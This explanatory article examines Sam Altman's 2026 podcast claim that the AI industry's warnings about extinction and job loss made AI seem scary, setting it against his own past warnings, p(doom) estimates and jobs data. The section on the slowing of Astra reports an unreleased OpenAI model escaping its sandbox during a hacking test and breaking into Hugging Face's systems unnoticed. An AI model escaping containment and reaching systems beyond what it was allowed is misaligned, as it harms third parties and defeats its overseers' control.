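# Sam Altman's claim that warnings of extinction and job loss made AI seem "scary"

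## What Altman said on the podcast

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Sunday 23 August 2026 the podcaster David Senra released an interview in which Altman criticised the way people in his own industry talk about artificial intelligence. He said many of them had told the public that AI might destroy the world or take half of all jobs, and that this made the technology seem "really scary". He also said the field had done badly at explaining the benefits. He wanted people to hear about AI as something that gives them power and freedom.

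The interview came out amid a rising backlash against the industry and its data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial interest in its reputation because it had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* notes. Some coverage presented Altman's remarks about the warnings as a personal confession, but in the published quotations he used the word "wrong" only about how quickly AI would upset existing businesses.

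### The people and the terms

Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises early-stage startups, from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a rival of OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to be OpenAI's vice president of research, according to The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. Fortune (2025) describes him as outspoken about AI's risks, including the loss of white-collar jobs.

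Senra's weekly programme began in 2025 with Daniel Ek of Spotify as the guest, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. The Altman episode runs for more than an hour and is mostly about business: what investing taught him, where his time goes, why OpenAI shut down its video generator and its web browser. A Chinese digest, Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), boils the conversation down to 23 points, and only two of them deal directly with how the industry explains itself to the public. (The digest dates the interview 24 August, perhaps because of the time difference.)

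Extinction risk means the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing that risk should be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* names Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among its signers.

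People who worry about such an outcome often estimate the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, informally called p(doom). The estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody can measure the probability. Some people count only extinction as catastrophe, while others include a world in which people survive but can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Two people who both say 25% may therefore disagree a good deal.

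Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many arguments for extinction risk involve a failure of alignment. In these arguments, somebody builds a system far more capable than any person, it pursues something its makers did not intend, and by then nobody can stop it. According to Huxiu, Altman said elsewhere in the interview that he agreed with those who predict doom that the technology is powerful and that developers should lean towards safety at every stage, but disagreed that the problem has no solution.

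He also told Senra that his two main worries were loss of control and too much power in one company, model or person. He thought safety work would get harder because the smartest models were about to overtake the smartest people, and that OpenAI would have to decide when to delay development. He attached no percentage to these risks. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had already slowed work on a model called Astra.

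### The passage on messaging

Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* has the longest English quotation of the passage. Altman's remarks defending public scepticism are in the Washington Examiner, and Huxiu's digest paraphrases Senra's question in Chinese.

Published quotations from the interview differ slightly, so it would be unwise to rely on any single word. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes Altman mocking would-be "benevolent dictators", while The New World prints "better than dictators". In the newsletter's version, he also carried a "Palm Trio" in the early 2000s, evidently a mishearing of Palm Treo, an early smartphone. The versions of his remarks on messaging are close. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) quotes "more power and personal freedom" and Windows Central quotes "more power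 and freedom", though the two may come from different moments in the conversation.

Senra asked Altman why everyone uses AI yet everyone hates it. Both claims are exaggerated, though the first has some support, since Altman told him that ChatGPT had reached a billion users in less than four years.

Altman began by partly siding with the public. He called it "a good feature of human society" that people have "some built-in inertia" and "some skepticism of rapid change", which he thought probably helped in times of turmoil. He therefore saw some of the distrust as healthy, and presumably would not want better publicity to remove all of it. The headlines left this out, although it qualifies everything he said next.

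Altman had also used the word "inertia" earlier in the conversation, for the habit that firms and customers have of sticking with the suppliers and tools they know. That use differs from the later one, because a company may keep its old accounting software without having any feelings about AI. Senra's point was that a person who distrusts AI may still use it every day.

Altman then turned to his own industry. "A lot of the people building AI", he said, had "been off saying there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world". Speaking in their voice, he added that they would "race ahead" anyway, "because otherwise those bad guys will do it first". He was objecting to the combination of giving the warning and building the technology regardless. A scientist who thinks a technology might kill everyone, and therefore refuses to work on it, has a frightening message but a coherent one. The people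 Altman described keep building, and their reason, that somebody worse would otherwise get there first, offers the listener no way out of the danger.

In his second imitation, which was about work, Altman said "50% of the jobs are going to go away in the next year" and then "we hope you are all okay". He commented that all this "seems really scary".

Altman was doing impressions, and he attributed neither figure to a particular person. Amodei's warning, for example, was about white-collar work, as Fortune reported, whereas the character in Altman's impression says that half of "the jobs" will go within a year. Altman did not argue in this passage that the figures were too high, though he came closer to doing so elsewhere in the interview. According to Huxiu, he said that in 2015 one camp thought nobody could build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human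 mental abilities) within ten years, while another expected that building it would destroy the world. He argued that forecasters should adjust because OpenAI had since made something that most people in 2015 would have considered very close to AGI, and the world had not been destroyed.

That argument is about whether the predictions are accurate. The complaint about messaging is about how they affect an audience, so whether it is justified would depend on that effect even if every number were correct.

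Altman then admitted that "we have not, as a field, done a very good job" of explaining "what the benefits are and how the downsides can be mitigated". He was also dissatisfied with the comforting answers that people in AI do give, such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) or a future in which "work will be optional". He said he had heard very little about why people should have "more power and freedom in the world, not less".

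Altman's complaint went beyond gloom. He also counted promises of free money and leisure as part of the failed messaging, apparently because they describe what people would receive but not who would be in charge. The same thought is behind his parody, elsewhere in the interview, of AI companies addressing the public as "dear peasants". His example of ordinary people having power was a coming boom in small businesses, which he said the field, including OpenAI, had not talked about enough.

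Altman therefore claims that warnings from the people who build AI have made the public afraid of it, and that the same people have explained its benefits badly. Either claim could be true without the other. A company could drop every warning and still not explain the benefits, or it could explain them very well to people who distrust AI for another reason, such as having lost work to a chatbot.

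### The Intel comparison

Senra also told a story about the chip maker Intel. As he told it, when Intel moved from integrated circuits to the microprocessor, a chip that holds a computer's whole central processor, its three founders saw that the technology was very important and might scare customers away. They put their other work aside to teach customers, investors and eventually the country at large. At one point, he said, Intel was running more courses than the local community college offered in total. Senra asked why nobody in AI was doing the same.

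In Huxiu's paraphrase, Altman replied that "we" should do more. He said OpenAI had tried some versions of this without getting them quite right, and he thought long, candid conversations like the one he was having were part of the education. Huxiu's heading for the exchange includes the claim that there is no excuse for the neglect, but it combines the question and answer, so it is unclear which of the two men said so.

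This answer is about OpenAI in particular, so it goes a little further than the remark about "the field". But Altman did not explain, at least in the digest, what those earlier attempts were or why they fell short, and he announced nothing new.

The comparison may not fit. Intel's customers were largely engineers who had to learn to program a microprocessor before they could put one in a product, so teaching them gave them a reason to buy. AI companies, if the premise of Senra's question is right, already have users but lack their approval. These people know the product well enough to use it, and a course on how it works may not win them over. It might even worry some of them more, since an honest course would have to cover how alignment can fail. The story does support Altman on a narrower point, though. Intel's founders, as Senra described them, spent their own working hours explaining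 the product, and Altman did not claim that his company had done as much.

### What he said he was wrong about

Altman used the word "wrong" in a different exchange, near the start of the interview. Senra had quoted Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had told the same podcast that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs. Altman was not convinced, citing his own earlier mistake. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected much more disruption to follow very quickly, above all in software. He said he had been "wrong about a few things", including the speed. Customers kept buying from the same companies and working in the same way. Altman was grateful for this, because it would make the transition "smoother and slower", but it also meant that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

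Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, places the admission in the same context, after the question about Lütke and shortly before a comparison with Blockbuster, the video-rental chain whose customers kept coming after Netflix began mailing DVDs. That exchange does not discuss how the industry talks to the public.

Altman gave speed as one of the "few things," but the published quotations do not identify the others. He could conceivably have had some of his own past warnings in mind, but he did not say so, and everything around the phrase concerns software companies and buying habits. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) also attributes the error to his estimate of the timeline. Even on the timeline, The Next Web notes, he did not specify which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considers mistaken.

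Windows Central nevertheless combined the two remarks in one headline, which said that Altman had admitted he was "wrong" about AI and "laments that he made the tech seem 'scary'". The article itself is more accurate. It says that the AI industry made the technology seem scary, and "wrong" appears in the quotation about GPT-4.

Other editors kept the subjects separate in their headlines. The Washington Examiner and the Free Press Journal ran headlines about the industry's failure to explain its benefits and didn't mention Altman being wrong. Wallstreetcn's *Altman“认错* has a headline about an admission of error and ties the error to the timeline and to economic inertia.

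Earlier in 2026, according to the Free Press Journal, Altman had said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a feared "job apocalypse". That remark may have added to the confusion, since anyone who remembered it could easily have heard the new admission as another one about jobs. The admission on Senra's programme was instead about how fast businesses change what they buy and how they work.

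Altman's pronouns are a fair guide to how much blame he accepted for the messaging. He attributed the talk of a 25% chance to "a lot of the people building AI", and the "we" in the warning is part of his imitation of someone giving it. He used "we" to include himself only when he discussed the failure to explain. So he accepted some of the blame, for himself and for OpenAI, for saying too little about the benefits and how to limit the harms, but not for scaring people. The Free Press Journal reports that some commentators took his words as an admission that the industry's messaging had backfired. That reading is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that he was admitting this about his own messaging.

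### Whom he was talking about

Altman didn't name anyone, but reporters linked his comments to Amodei or Anthropic. SiliconANGLE called them "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to Amodei. TechRadar reported only that people believed they were about Amodei, and Huxiu described Anthropic as the obvious target.

Most of these judgements are about a different part of the interview. SiliconANGLE was discussing Altman's charge that frightened people want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and Huxiu was discussing his attack on people who want to keep the technology in the hands of a few companies. The New World was referring to the parody, which it connected with a recent post on X in which Amodei wrote that a marketing campaign would not win back the public's trust. The Free Press Journal did apply the inference to the messaging passage, pointing to Amodei's repeated warnings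 about jobs.

The inference that Altman meant Amodei is reasonable. Amodei had been predicting heavy job losses for more than a year, he runs OpenAI's rival, and the line about racing ahead of "bad guys" resembles a familiar argument for why a company worried about safety should build advanced AI at all. But it is still an inference, and "a lot of the people building AI" refers to more than one chief executive. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

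## The extinction warning, and Altman's own record of giving it

The case that Altman had Amodei in mind rests largely on the number. On 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, asked Amodei on a stage in Washington for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Reporters usually quote lower figures for other famous people who worry about AI. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) puts Elon Musk's estimate at up to 20%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts that of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10% to 20%.

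### What the 25% covers

Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", not that AI would destroy the world. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that things go south, "specifically that it destroys humanity", but that wording was its own. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reproduced a post from the summit that said the question was about the probability that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar took the answer to include badly misused AI and threats to the systems a society depends on, as well as existential risks.

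The broader reading fits what Amodei said at greater length on the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast in 2023. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, on the scale of human civilisation, at somewhere between 10% and 25%. He included faults in the models, people or nations misusing them, conflicts that AI might provoke, and a society that cannot cope. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, still gives his range as 10% to 25%. The number Altman mocked is therefore the top of that range, and much of the range of outcomes it covers would leave most people alive.

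Amodei's 25% chance that things go really badly and 75% chance that they go really well also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a future in which AI does a fair amount of both good and harm. He may have been counting every outcome that wasn't really good as bad, which would make his warning much milder than it sounds. More likely, he was rounding in front of an audience. Either way, the 25% figure is a poor match for "destroy the world".

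In fairness to Altman, two weeks after he parodied the industry's warnings, somebody in the industry said almost exactly the same thing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, a lower figure than Amodei's but for a much worse outcome. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) under human control.

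Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, which also suggested why p(doom) figures alarm the public. People in AI labs can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people elsewhere compare it with the risk they would accept on a flight, which is far lower. This supports Altman's complaint about how the warnings sound, but it doesn't show that they are false.

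### His own warnings, 2015 to 2023

Altman gave this kind of warning before OpenAI existed. In a February 2015 blog post, "Machine intelligence, part 1", he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He also wrote that the machine wouldn't have to be evil to wipe people out. It might not care much about them either way, and kill them while pursuing some other goal that needed the resources they were using.

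A second part, published soon afterwards, called on governments to regulate the work. Altman wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first such machine would matter a great deal. He would mimic a less careful version of this idea on Senra's programme eleven years later, without the role for government.

Altman's most quoted line on the subject also dates from 2015. He told a technology conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies", as quoted in Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. He was joking, and it would be unfair to read "probably most likely" as an estimate. The blog post, which he wrote with some care, gives no odds for the threat. In both the joke and his later impression, someone announces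 a catastrophe and goes on building. Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015.

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman for the best and worst cases for AI. He said the best case was so good that you would sound crazy describing it. The worst was "lights out for all of us", which he thought was important to say, although he worried more about accidental misuse in the short term. The warning does not seem to have deterred investors. That month, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was putting a further $10 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of just under $29 billion.

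Two interviews from that March show why Altman thought such talk was useful. He told ABC News that people should be happy that OpenAI was a "little bit scared" of its own creation (quoted in Fortune, 2023). When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long predicted that superhuman AI will kill everyone, Altman said there was some chance of that, and that "if we don't treat it as potentially real, we won't put enough effort" into solving it.

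In 2023 Altman thought AI builders should talk about extinction because their fear would reassure the public that they were being careful and would direct effort towards the problem. His 2026 complaint is about listeners who cannot help with the problem and are not reassured by the fear. Both views could be right about different audiences, but he did not distinguish between those audiences in 2023, when his interviews reached both.

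On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence from 2015 about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear. Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not use the word extinction, but he asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable models.

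Two weeks later, on 30 May, he signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement, which does use the word "extinction". It gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all of those could sign. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could honestly sign it, so Altman's signature is compatible with thinking 25% absurd. His signature is harder to reconcile with unease about the public hearing such warnings at all. The Center presented the statement as a way to open up discussion, because experts had found it difficult to voice their concerns about the most severe risks.

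### A softer tone in 2025

By 2025 Altman was still giving the warnings, but less prominently. In June, in his blog post "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that superintelligence was already arriving and that living through the change would feel fairly manageable. He said developers had to solve the alignment problem first, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. The post raised the same two worries he would later name to Senra, loss of control and concentration of power, but in a much more optimistic context.

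When the comedian Theo Von asked him that July whether there should be "a slowing things down", Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts but offered a hopeful vision, according to Fortune (2025). The same week, at a Federal Reserve conference, he was blunter about his fears. An adversary might get superintelligence first and use it before anyone else could defend themselves. People might lose control of a system that resisted them. Or society might hand over more and more decisions to models that nobody fully understood, even if no machine turned hostile.

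Altman seems to have come to take this last possibility more seriously. In October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. His interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson a month earlier had dealt with more immediate problems, such as whether ChatGPT should alert the authorities about a suicidal child at the expense of the user's privacy. According to Fortune (2025), all of his thinking in that interview involved a trade-off between freedom and safety. The same trade-off appears in the Senra interview, where he accused frightened people of getting the balance wrong.

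He had reversed his position on regulation. When he testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The licensing agency he had asked for two years earlier would have imposed a very similar requirement.

### The slowing of Astra

The podcast came out during OpenAI's worst safety scare. That summer, during an internal test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company already had monitoring tools that could detect what a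 model was trying to do. It had not used them in this test because it had underestimated the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. At that level, the safeguards must be in place during development as well as before release.

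On 18 August, five days before the podcast, TIME reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum" (quoted in Forkast). He said no single event had led to the pause. 杨 reported that several research results had shown varying degrees of misalignment as the models improved faster than researchers expected, but that Altman did not want anyone to take the pause as a sign of imminent catastrophe.

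In a later account of Astra's development, OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. The model came out in early September as GPT-6 Astra. By then OpenAI had concluded that it did meet the critical threshold: with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released it with stronger protections. Later that month it decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The delays lasted weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to start and end them. Still, the company gave up some of its lead when it had already filed to sell shares, and that is better evidence of what Altman believes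 than anything he said on a podcast.

### What he said after the podcast

On 11 September, two days after Coxon's warning had spread around the world, Altman spoke with Alyson Shontell, the editor of Fortune. According to the transcript in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called the episode "a conversation that the world is overdue for" and said he was "mostly grateful" that more people were grappling with the issues. People who build AI had set off that conversation by saying that it might kill everyone, and less than three weeks before the interview Altman had described that kind of talk as the industry's great mistake.

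He also went further on pausing than he had before. He said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can monitor and control the model and that it does what they intend. Shontell reports that he called no gamble with humanity acceptable and said he would have no trouble defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, adds that he wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside. Altman had made no such offer when Von asked him about slowing down in July 2025.

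Altman has come closest to giving his own odds in an interview published on 5 October, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026). He told Shontell that nobody should take a 10% risk of AI killing everybody by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI had not and would not. (Hubinger's 10% was for the next ten years, so Altman was rejecting the same risk over a shorter period.) His answer implies that he believes the true figure is below 10%, but he did not say how far below, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has asked him for the number. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that, in another October interview, Altman distinguished bounded risks, which he thought the world should accept, from catastrophic ones.

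Altman's basic belief has therefore changed less than his tone. From 2015 to 2026 he has held that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, most likely through a system people cannot control. He emphasized extinction in 2023 and benefits in 2025, then moved partway back under the pressure of events. His view of who should restrain developers did change. He wanted a licensing agency in 2023 and opposed compulsory approval in 2025. By late 2026 he was talking about common standards for the industry and his own willingness to stop.

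### The argument that doom did not happen

Altman argued that the forecasts should change because something close to AGI had arrived and the world had survived it. This was partly a reply to critics from OpenAI's early days, when, according to Huxiu, it was under heavy pressure from people who believed it could never make AGI safe. Altman told Senra that the technology could already even help research and improve itself, yet the bad predictions had not come true.

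Altman agrees with these critics that the technology is powerful and requires caution, and disputes only that the problem is insoluble. His argument therefore responds to Yudkowsky. It does little to answer Amodei, who puts the chance of things going really well at three in four and so cannot think the problem is insoluble.

Altman thinks the problem can be solved because of iterative deployment. OpenAI releases each generation of its models to hundreds of millions of people as early as it can. It watches where alignment and the safety systems fail and where restrictions are tighter than users need, then applies the lessons to the next model. He thinks nobody can solve the problem while cut off from reality. According to The Next Web, he told Senra that OpenAI had made more progress on safety than its critics expected because it released products to real users.

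This method is sensible if developers can find faults while they are still small enough to repair, and if what they learn from a weaker model applies to a stronger one. The Hugging Face break-in casts doubt on the first condition. The model responsible had not been released, so user feedback could not have caught the fault, and the harm reached another company before deployment began. OpenAI therefore turned to remedies other than user feedback. It isolated its training systems better, extended its monitoring and began to require an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use a model.

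### How far survival should move a forecast

How much the last decade should change anyone's mind depends on what the pessimists expected to happen during it. The example below shows the size of the effect. Its inputs are made up except for the starting figure, which is Amodei's number for a vaguer event, "AI will end in disaster".

A 25% chance of disaster means that 250 of 1,000 possible futures end in disaster. If the pessimistic view gave a 50% chance of the disaster arriving by now, it would already have happened in 125 of those 250. Since it hasn't happened, ours must be one of the remaining 875 futures, of which 125 still end in disaster. The probability has dropped from 25% to about 14%.

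Now suppose that, on the same view, only 2% of the 250 bad futures would have ended in disaster by now, because the danger lies in stronger systems that nobody has built yet. Removing those five futures leaves 245 bad ones among 995, or about 24.6%, so ten years of survival barely change the forecast.

In general, if *p* is the starting probability of disaster and *q* is the chance that a coming disaster would have struck already, the new probability is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). With *p* at 25%:

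| Chance that a coming disaster would have struck by now (*q*) | Probability of disaster after surviving this far |
|---|---|
| 2% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 14.3% |
| 67% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 3.2% |

The third row is the most relevant because Altman considers a 10% risk unacceptable. Survival alone would lower the pessimists' estimate from 25% to 10% only if they had thought that a disaster, if one was coming, had a two-in-three chance of happening by now.

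Some people may have thought so in 2015, but the warnings on record mostly look like the 2% case. Altman's own blog post was about superhuman machine intelligence, which by his account in August 2026 was only just arriving. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, told the Bankless podcast in 2023 that the chance of doom might approach 50-50 "shortly after" AI systems reached human level, Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to "the AGI era" only when Astra came out. If he is right, the period Christiano was talking about has barely begun, and it is too early to say his forecast failed. Christiano was still worried when he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it",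 according to Axios.

Altman could fairly object that a forecast which barely falls with each safe year is too hard to prove wrong. Anyone who holds the 2% version should explain what else would lower the number. The natural answer is evidence about alignment, and Altman can cite some that is stronger than the fact that humanity has survived so far. About a billion people use ChatGPT and, he says, the great majority think it is safe. If the pessimists expected even weak systems to be unmanageable, that should count against their view.

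Evidence of this kind can also raise the estimated risk. In the first case, a decade of survival had cut it to about 14%, or odds of one to six. If an escape like the one at Hugging Face is twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that is not, the odds double to one to three. That returns the risk to 25%, cancelling the whole decade's reduction. The factor of two is invented, and someone who thinks a contained accident mostly teaches developers to be careful would choose a smaller one. But Altman himself treated the incident as strong evidence. He told Shontell that it led to OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy, and that his reaction had been "we're in a different league now".

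He had already conceded to Senra that safety work gets harder from here. People could still outthink the models of the safe decade he cites.

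## The warning about jobs, and what has happened to work

The warning about jobs is easier to check than the one about extinction, because its best-known version came with a deadline and statisticians count jobs every month. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. He meant starting jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. The low end of his unemployment range is about where the US rate peaked after the 2008 financial crisis.

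### What Altman's impression changed

Altman didn't say whose warning he was mimicking on Senra's programme, but Amodei's is the likeliest original.

| | Altman's impression, August 2026 | Amodei's forecast, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs | "50% of the jobs" | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
| When | "in the next year" | Within one to five years |
| How certain | "are going to go away" | Could go away |
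| Unemployment | No figure | 10% to 20% |
| What to do about it | "we hope you are all okay" | Warn workers, retrain them, tax AI companies |

The change in scope makes the biggest difference. If half of all jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found another, more than half the workforce would be unemployed, several times the rate Amodei predicted. Altman also gave only the earliest date in Amodei's range.

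The last row is the least fair to Amodei. He told Axios that "the first step is warn", then suggested further steps, including a "token tax" under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. He admitted that this was against his own financial interest. These ideas may be inadequate, but he did offer the public more than good wishes.

Altman was doing an impression, though, and other people have made faster forecasts. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Reporters have also blurred Amodei's prediction by leaving out "entry-level". Both Rogelberg and Moneywise's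 *Sam Altman says he was initially wrong about AI* give it as the loss of 50% of white-collar jobs. So Altman's version may be a decent picture of what the public hears, which is what he was complaining about, but it is a poor picture of what Amodei said. Altman knew the narrower version, because he had discussed it in an interview a year earlier.

Amodei's position has since changed more than once, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. In May he sounded much milder, suggesting that when AI does 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% until it fills their day. In June he returned to the darker view, saying that significant, enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

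### Altman's own statements about jobs

Altman talked about destroying jobs before Anthropic existed. In 2015, according to Gizmodo, he said "My job is to help people destroy jobs". In 2023 he complained to The Atlantic that many people working on AI pretended it would never replace anyone. He said jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop".

He held that view through 2025 but sounded more hopeful. In June, a few weeks after Amodei's warning, he said on his brother Jack's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away" but that people would always find new things to do. *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in August he told the video host Cleo Abram that "some classes of jobs will totally go away". He worried less about 22-year-olds than about 62-year-olds who don't want to retrain. He thought a new graduate should feel like "the luckiest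 kid in all of history".

Altman was gloomier on 11 March 2026, at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock. He said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this balance changes if it becomes hard in many jobs to "outwork a GPU" (the kind of chip that runs AI models). He expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment" and said, "I don't think anyone knows what to do". His remarks are uncomfortably close to the views of the person he would imitate five months later, who expects the technology to hurt people, keeps building it and has no answer for them. The quotations come from *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

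On 26 May, Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is unlikely to cause* (2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong about this". He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about", as ITPro quoted him.

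In May he still defended having given the warning, although the danger had not arrived. He said people had told him that he could have saved the world "a lot of fear mongering". He replied that he had seen a real risk and thought "we should probably talk about it", and added that "it still may", apparently meaning that it might yet happen. In August he criticised others for giving similar warnings, without telling his audience that he had once done so too.

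Rogelberg and Moneywise pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares when Altman changed his position, and Moneywise added that making the product look less intimidating could help the sale. That is a good reason to check his claim against other evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. By May 2026, the job losses he had expected had not appeared in the unemployment figures.

### Two reasons, and one inbox

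Altman gave different reasons for his change of mind in May and in August. In Sydney he said that many jobs have a "human part" that AI cannot replace. He had let an AI system answer his email and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, then gone back to answering them himself. "We really do care about our interactions with people", he explained. He couldn't imagine handing that work over any time soon, although it took up a huge amount of his time.

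On Senra's programme, Altman blamed inertia, saying he had used computers the same way for 20 years. He said that with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, he no longer needed to paste text between messaging apps or scroll through his email for the least painful message to open. He still did both because, as he put it in remarks quoted by The Next Web, something in his mind was "encoded" to regard such chores as "what it means to work".

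These accounts have very different consequences for jobs. If Altman answers his own messages because he and the people who write to him value it, he will probably keep doing so however good the software gets, and the same may be true of a nurse or a salesman. If he does it out of habit, software could take over the work. He might say that he values writing the replies but sorts the messages only out of habit, which would make the two accounts consistent. But most of an office job may be more like the sorting, and software could take over that part.

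### How economic inertia works

Altman had assumed that organisations would rebuild their work around new models almost as fast as the models improved. Economic inertia, the attachment of firms and customers to what they already use, surprised him. According to SiliconANGLE, he had not accounted for software, data access, compliance, budgets, employees' responsibilities and customers' expectations.

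In a hypothetical case, OpenAI releases a model that can settle simple insurance claims. An insurer already pays another supplier for its claims software, under a contract with two years left. Once the insurer finds room in the budget, its technical staff must connect the model to customer records in several old systems. Lawyers then have to decide whether the model may see medical details and who is responsible when it wrongly refuses a claim. Managers have to decide which decisions still need a person. The claims handlers must then start using the model, and many will keep opening each file themselves because that is how they learned the job. The insurer can't tell whether it needs fewer handlers until they do use it, and by then OpenAI may have released several better models.

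A more capable model does little to shorten most of these steps. A two-year contract, for example, runs for two years regardless of what OpenAI releases. But the technical work may take less time, because agents that write code can connect old systems faster than people can.

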